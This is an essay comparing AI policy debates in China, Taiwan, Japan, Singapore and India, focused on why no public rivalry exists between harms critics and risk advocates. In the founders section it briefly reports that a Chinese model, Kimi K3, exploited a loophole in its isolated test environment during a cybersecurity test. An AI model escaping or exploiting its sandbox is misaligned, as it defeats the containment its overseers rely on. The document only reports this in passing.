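Censorship could distort a survey in two ways. Some people may hide their views because they don't know who will read their answers. Others may answer honestly but without having heard bad news that censors removed.

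The student survey is some evidence against the first problem. The researchers paid respondents through WeChat, so a nervous student had reason to doubt that the answers were anonymous. Yet surveillance, probably the most sensitive subject on the list, ranked first. But the question was about AI surveillance in general, and it was easier to answer frankly because a student could have been thinking of a company or a foreign government.

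This result also matters for the institutional explanations. In Zhu's review, Chinese scholars wrote very little about government surveillance. If students at the two best universities worry most about surveillance, the journals rarely cover it for some reason other than a lack of interest.

The second problem is harder to deal with, because even honest answers don't show what people would think after an open debate. But for censorship to explain the whole gap with America, about half of the Chinese respondents who gave KPMG the favourable answer would have to change their minds after such a debate. People in other developing countries also tend to be more hopeful about AI than Americans are, and many of those countries censor much less than China does.

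So the optimism is probably real, though smaller than the surveys make it look. To that extent it is an alternative to the institutional explanations, because people who are content have little reason to protest even if they are free to.

### The last bus

An essay in the magazine Asterisk argues that much of what looks like enthusiasm for AI in China is fear of being left behind, which people learned from the mass layoffs of the 1990s.

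As China moved towards a market economy, its state-owned companies cut more than 24 million jobs by the end of 1999. The north-east suffered most. In Tiexi, a district of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. They often also lost the housing, medical care, pensions and childcare that their employers had provided. Meanwhile the Pearl River Delta in the south was growing rich. Officials presented the change as inevitable, and many people concluded that those who failed had been lazy or unskilled.

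The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the belief that if you miss this bus, you miss everything. In the early 2000s people felt this way about learning English, and later about learning to code. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses in AI. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw on their phones, although the state had warned about its security.

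On this reading, someone who tells a pollster that AI brings more benefits than drawbacks may mean only that ignoring it is too risky. Asterisk cites polling in which 95% of respondents were willing to accept AI and 49% believed it would replace jobs, answers that both hopeful and frightened people could give.

The essay is persuasive about the wording of polls but less so about how common resignation is. Its evidence for that is history and anecdotes, and by its own account some of the enthusiasm is genuine. A pollster could test the idea fairly cheaply by asking people whether anyone could slow the spread of AI, and whether they would still use it if their colleagues didn't.

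If many people in China are resigned to AI, both camps would struggle to find supporters, because harms critics and risk advocates, though they disagree about a lot, both think that people can still change what happens with AI. Someone who thinks AI will advance regardless will pay for an AI course and worry in private.

The resignation explanation depends heavily on the institutional ones. Asterisk points out that Americans who want to regulate or stop AI believe they can still steer it, while Chinese workers laid off in the 1990s had no such choice. After three decades without independent unions or campaign groups, most people would conclude that they had no choice either. But resignation seems a poor description of experts, since Zeng Yi and Lao Dongyan both act as if they expect somebody to listen.

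### Founders who say little

American company heads make many claims that a harms critic can call advertising. Musk predicts that AI will make work optional and money irrelevant, and Amodei warns about AI agents while his company sells them.

Yaqiu Wang finds that Chinese founders behave differently. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, rarely gives interviews. When asked why he builds humanoids, Wang Xingxing, the head of the robot maker Unitree, always says that it makes money. Yaqiu Wang calls this an "I know my place" mentality and thinks founders learned it from what happened to others. Jack Ma of Alibaba disappeared from public view after he criticised financial regulators. More recently, the authorities stopped executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while investigating its sale to Meta.

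If Wang is right, the founders' silence is another effect of state power, so this account also depends on the institutional explanations. The founders also have a commercial reason to stay silent. Chinese companies compete mainly over practical products, such as shopping assistants, and forecasts of doom don't help sell them.

Recent statements show the silence is only partial. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told its annual conference that the company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. That goal is as ambitious as any in Silicon Valley, though Wu presented it as an opportunity. Jie Tang of Z.ai has supported an international call for limits on AI.

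Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, gives two more examples. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by Liang, warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk Americans were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks".

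Xu's remark could itself be an explanation, since people may not argue about dangers they haven't yet faced. But Hu Xijin cites an estimate that Chinese models are only three to six months behind American ones, and the feud over the pause letter was about GPT-4, which Chinese models passed long ago. Thorbecke also reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its isolated environment during a cybersecurity test.

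Chinese founders talk about both superintelligence and risk, but seldom together. They rarely tell the public that their own product could end humanity, which is the claim American critics find most suspicious. In China that warning comes mainly from professors, and apart from Zhang Bo of RealAI, few of them have anything to sell. A harms critic could argue that Andrew Yao is wrong about superintelligence, but would find it hard to dismiss his warnings as marketing.

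## Do other countries bear the explanations out?

Other places share only some of the conditions that set China apart from the United States, so comparing them can help show which of those conditions matter. Taiwan and Japan are democracies, where people can form groups and criticise the government. Singapore restricts protest and political campaigning but welcomes AI safety researchers. India has well-organised AI harms critics.

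The explanations predict different things about these four places:

- If limits on independent organisations are decisive, Taiwan, Japan and India should have a public rivalry and Singapore should not.
- If effective-altruist money is decisive, the rivalry should appear wherever donors paid for work on catastrophic risk.
- If Chinese language or culture matters most, Taiwan should resemble mainland China.

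A state-set agenda, careers that depend on the state, and limits on organisations are all weaker in democracies, so the three explanations predict much the same differences between countries. Comparing these four places therefore can't show which explanations are right.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's harms critics are easy to find. When the government drafted a basic law on AI, the Taiwan Association for Human Rights responded with *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air*. The association objected to an article telling officials not to let their reading of other laws hinder new technology, because it feared the article could override the protection of personal data. It also criticised the state's own use of AI, including a system that drafts criminal rulings for the courts and a justice ministry tool that estimates who will reoffend.

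A second group complained that the draft put technological development above everything else. The Judicial Reform Foundation's *Is Anyone There?* calls for enforceable rights, such as the right to an explanation of an automated decision and the right to opt out of one.

Both groups openly attacked a government bill, and neither blamed AI risk advocates for its faults, but it's unclear how many such advocates Taiwan has. A research engineer in Tokyo mentions also teaching technical AI safety to students in Taipei (Ajay, in *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*), but Taiwanese groups working on catastrophic risk, and their funding, remain largely unexamined.

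People in Taiwan could at least read about the American rivalry. In August 2023, the Taipei Times carried Émile Torres's complaint that human extinction makes a more captivating story than Kenyan workers earning $1.32 an hour.

Taiwan also shares the mainland's vocabulary. Its AI Basic Act, which the president promulgated on 14 January 2026, uses lunli for ethics and anquan for safety. Like the mainland's safety frameworks, the act covers several kinds of concern together. Its list of principles includes human autonomy and privacy, and one principle pairs anquan with cybersecurity.

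Taiwan uses the same words as the mainland and has no visible feud, as the language explanation predicts. But this is weak support, because Taiwan may have too few risk advocates for a feud in any language. Its harms critics also readily attack ministries by name in Chinese.

After the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, described a "progress camp" and a "safety camp" that were beginning to merge. This is close to Chen Yun's division between accelerationists and supporters of superalignment, but Tang was speaking in English about the international debate, and many Americans divide the field the same way. Tang later attended the San Francisco meeting of AI safety institutes to explain how Taiwan deals with harms from synthetic AI, and so evidently saw present harms as a proper subject for such a meeting.

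### Japan

Japan is a better test of the money explanation because Koskinen's 2026 post, *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*, gives figures for funding and staffing. It describes about ten organisations that run almost entirely on volunteers. Shiba AI Lab has about 35 researchers and practically no budget. Koskinen expects the groups to employ the equivalent of 2.5 full-time people in 2027 without new money. With another $2.1 million, they could employ 44.

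The groups have tried to raise money. People close to Koskinen submitted 20 to 25 grant applications this year and got only tiny sums for hiring venues. Getting a Western grant can take 50 to 200 hours of work, and some researchers don't know that foreign funding exists. Others can't accept it for visa, tax or banking reasons. Koskinen helps run one of the groups, AI Safety Tokyo, and wants donors to read the post, so its estimates may overstate what more money would achieve.

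This supports the view that Chinese law is only part of the reason effective-altruist money is scarce in China. If the law were the whole reason, we would expect donors to have spent much more in Japan. Like the unfunded founder in Lao Mein's post, the Japanese groups struggle with applications to Western funders.

Japan also has a well-funded government AI safety institute. Its supplementary budget rose from about $2.4 million to about $56 million in a year, and it had 31 staff in April 2026, according to Koskinen. Almost none of this money reaches the volunteers. The institute runs no grant programme, and its ministry wants to encourage investment in AI. Many of the institute's leaders are also executives at large technology companies. So a democracy can also have a well-funded official institute and hardly any paid risk advocates outside it.

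Ajay, whose employer has a contract with the institute, thinks money isn't the main problem. He thinks Japan first needs to decide which part of AI safety it wants to be good at, and that its officials are too slow to adapt. AI Safety Tokyo has called the country "very accelerationist".

None of these writers names hostile harms critics among the obstacles. This is weak evidence that such critics are not an obstacle, since Koskinen and Ajay both complain freely about other obstacles. But both write for people already interested in AI safety, and neither discusses Japanese groups that work on discrimination or surveillance. Without evidence about those groups, we can't say whether they criticise the risk advocates.

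### Singapore

Singapore has received some of the money that Japan lacks. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a major donor to work on catastrophic risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends that he give $336,000 to the Singapore AI Safety Hub, out of a round worth $34.33 million. No group on its list is based in Japan, Taiwan or India. The list covers only one donor in one year, but it fits what Koskinen reports about Japan.

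Singapore's government works willingly with AI safety researchers. In 2025 it brought researchers together to agree on which safety problems to work on first, and published their priorities in the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, then chose Singapore for its first foreign office. Singapore's Economic Development Board posted FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI establishes first international office in Singapore* (2026), on its website.

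The hub's members work on practical tools, such as ways to check what an AI system is running. Ajay reports that they showed a prototype at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2026. A project that began at the hub published an independent audit of a DeepSeek model, and Chinese media covered the audit. Ajay describes similar cooperation in the Philippines, where a House of Representatives working group invited Safe AI Philippines to speak about an AI bill in July 2026.

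Singapore would be the most informative of the four places for understanding China, because it has both money for work on catastrophic risk and a managed civil society. If harms critics there attacked the hub in public, that would show that tight limits on politics aren't enough to prevent a feud. If they resented it but kept quiet, the limits would seem more important. But Singapore's harms critics haven't been examined either, and the risk advocates' good relations with the government don't show that nobody else objects to them.

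### India

India comes closest to the Western rivalry. In February 2026, shortly before New Delhi hosted the fourth global AI summit, the Indian digital rights group Internet Freedom Foundation and the Washington think tank Center for the Study of Organized Hate published *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding*. The report cites the criticism that a "speculative existential risk narrative" had drawn attention away from real harms to privacy and fairness, and welcomes the wider agenda of the 2025 Paris summit.

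This takes up only a few lines of the report, which is mainly about the Indian government and technology companies. It covers state surveillance, the use of AI to demonise religious minorities, and public services that exclude people, such as a rural jobs scheme in which some workers lost their employment because of mandatory biometric checks.

The research and campaign group IT for Change made the complaint about risk more directly. Shobhit S. and Sanjay (2026), in *AI Governance from the South*, write that the emphasis on "AI safety" confines governance to "technical and often speculative risks" and neglects continuing inequality. American harms critics make a very similar argument, but the two writers blame institutions in the Global North, much as Hu Xijin and Li Yuhua suspected Americans. The AI Now Institute has published a more conciliatory argument that whether a danger is existential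 also depends on how exposed and vulnerable a society is. On this view, AI could threaten the existence of poorer societies even without superintelligence.

Indian risk advocates have not answered in the same tone, partly because there are few of them. AI Safety India's *Fundamentals of Safe AI* (2025) describes the group as a new initiative. In February 2026 the training organisation BlueDot Impact hosted an online meeting for people organising such groups in India (*AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event*, 2026). A regional non-profit raised $100,000 for AI Safety Asia's *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026*. That is more than most Japanese groups have, but it would not cover many salaries.

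Balaraman Ravindran, the most prominent Indian voice on AI safety, partly agrees with the critics. He is a computer scientist who chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI. In the podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), he argues that where AI could improve basic health care and schooling, it would be wrong to open the conversation with a "0.0001 percent existential risk". But he denies that India abandoned safety, and says the risks from the most advanced models have since changed quickly.

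People from the two camps also work together. Ravindran helped launch a research network on trustworthy AI with Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab (Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South*). Two people from Aneja's organisation took part in the IT for Change roundtable behind Shobhit S. and Sanjay's brief. The Future Society, for which the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended another $336,000, was one of the roundtable's organisers. At the summit, Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect spoke about both job losses and the race to superintelligence, according to CIOL's *AI Safety Connect at India AI Impact Summit*.

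In India, the quarrel is therefore one-sided. Harms critics say that talk of catastrophe does damage, but no local camp says the same about them. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that after the summit, critics complained more about companies' influence and the physical exclusion of civil society.

### Predictions and results

The middle three columns give each explanation's answer to whether a public rivalry should exist.

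| Place | If limits on organisations decide | If money decides | If language decides | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Yes | Unclear: funding unexamined | No | None found; risk advocates largely unexamined |
| Japan | Yes | No | No prediction | None found; harms critics unexamined |
| Singapore | No | Perhaps, on a small scale | No prediction | Unexamined: harms critics |
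| India | Yes | No, or only a weak one | No prediction | Harms critics attack "AI safety"; little reply |

The limits explanation fits worst if it means that a free society will have a feud. The money explanation fits a little better, since Japan has neither the money nor a visible rivalry. But the table gives no strong reason to prefer the money explanation, because filling in the half-empty cells could change the result. For example, one bitter exchange in a Japanese newspaper would weaken the money explanation and strengthen the limits explanation.

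Several of the causes also vary together. Japan is politically free, but its risk advocates have little money, while Singapore's have more money but less political freedom. None of the four is known to have both free organisations and well-funded risk advocates, as the United States and Britain do.

Continental Europe has organisations that are free to campaign and at least some money, and it shows signs of the argument between harms critics and risk advocates. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from AlgorithmWatch, a German-Swiss group that campaigns on present harms, discusses the claim that superintelligence dwarfs all other problems. It notes that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. The European case fits the money and limits explanations equally well. It also suggests that harms critics can object to American money without a rich rival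 in their own city.

Language affects what people argue about and which arguments we can find. Koskinen and Ajay write in English, and both Taiwanese groups published their complaints in English too. India's critics often work in English, which makes it easier for them to join the American argument and for outsiders to find them when they do. Japanese, Hindi or Taiwanese media could contain a livelier quarrel than anything in these sources. The risk groups in Japan and India are also young, and a feud may develop if they grow.

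### Needed, or enough?

A condition may be necessary for a feud without being enough to start one, just as a fire needs oxygen but oxygen alone doesn't start a fire.

If Taiwan and Japan have no such rivalry, freedom to organise is not enough to produce one. It could still be necessary, because two camps can hardly keep up a public rivalry for years if neither can form an organisation, hire staff or publish what it likes. In that case, China's limits on these activities would be enough on their own to prevent a rivalry.

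The government's restrictions still might not be the reason China has no public rivalry between the two groups. If the government dropped them all, harms critics might attack ministries, as Taiwan's do, and risk advocates might focus on applying for grants, as they do in Tokyo. In that case, China would still have no rivalry.

A lasting feud in a country that restricts organisations as tightly as China does would show that such feuds don't require freedom to organise. The closest case is the Chinese lawyers' dispute about criminal AI, but it stayed within one discipline.

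Money seems less necessary, at least for criticism from one side. The Indian groups criticised "AI safety" even though Indian risk advocates had little money. But the critics had their own organisations. IT for Change could bring together groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America and publish the complaint under its own name, whereas Liu Yanhong, who made a similar complaint in China, had only a law journal. Limits on organisations may therefore explain why China lacks even the one-sided criticism found in India. Neither country has a quarrel in which both sides attack, perhaps because the independent risk camp is small in both.
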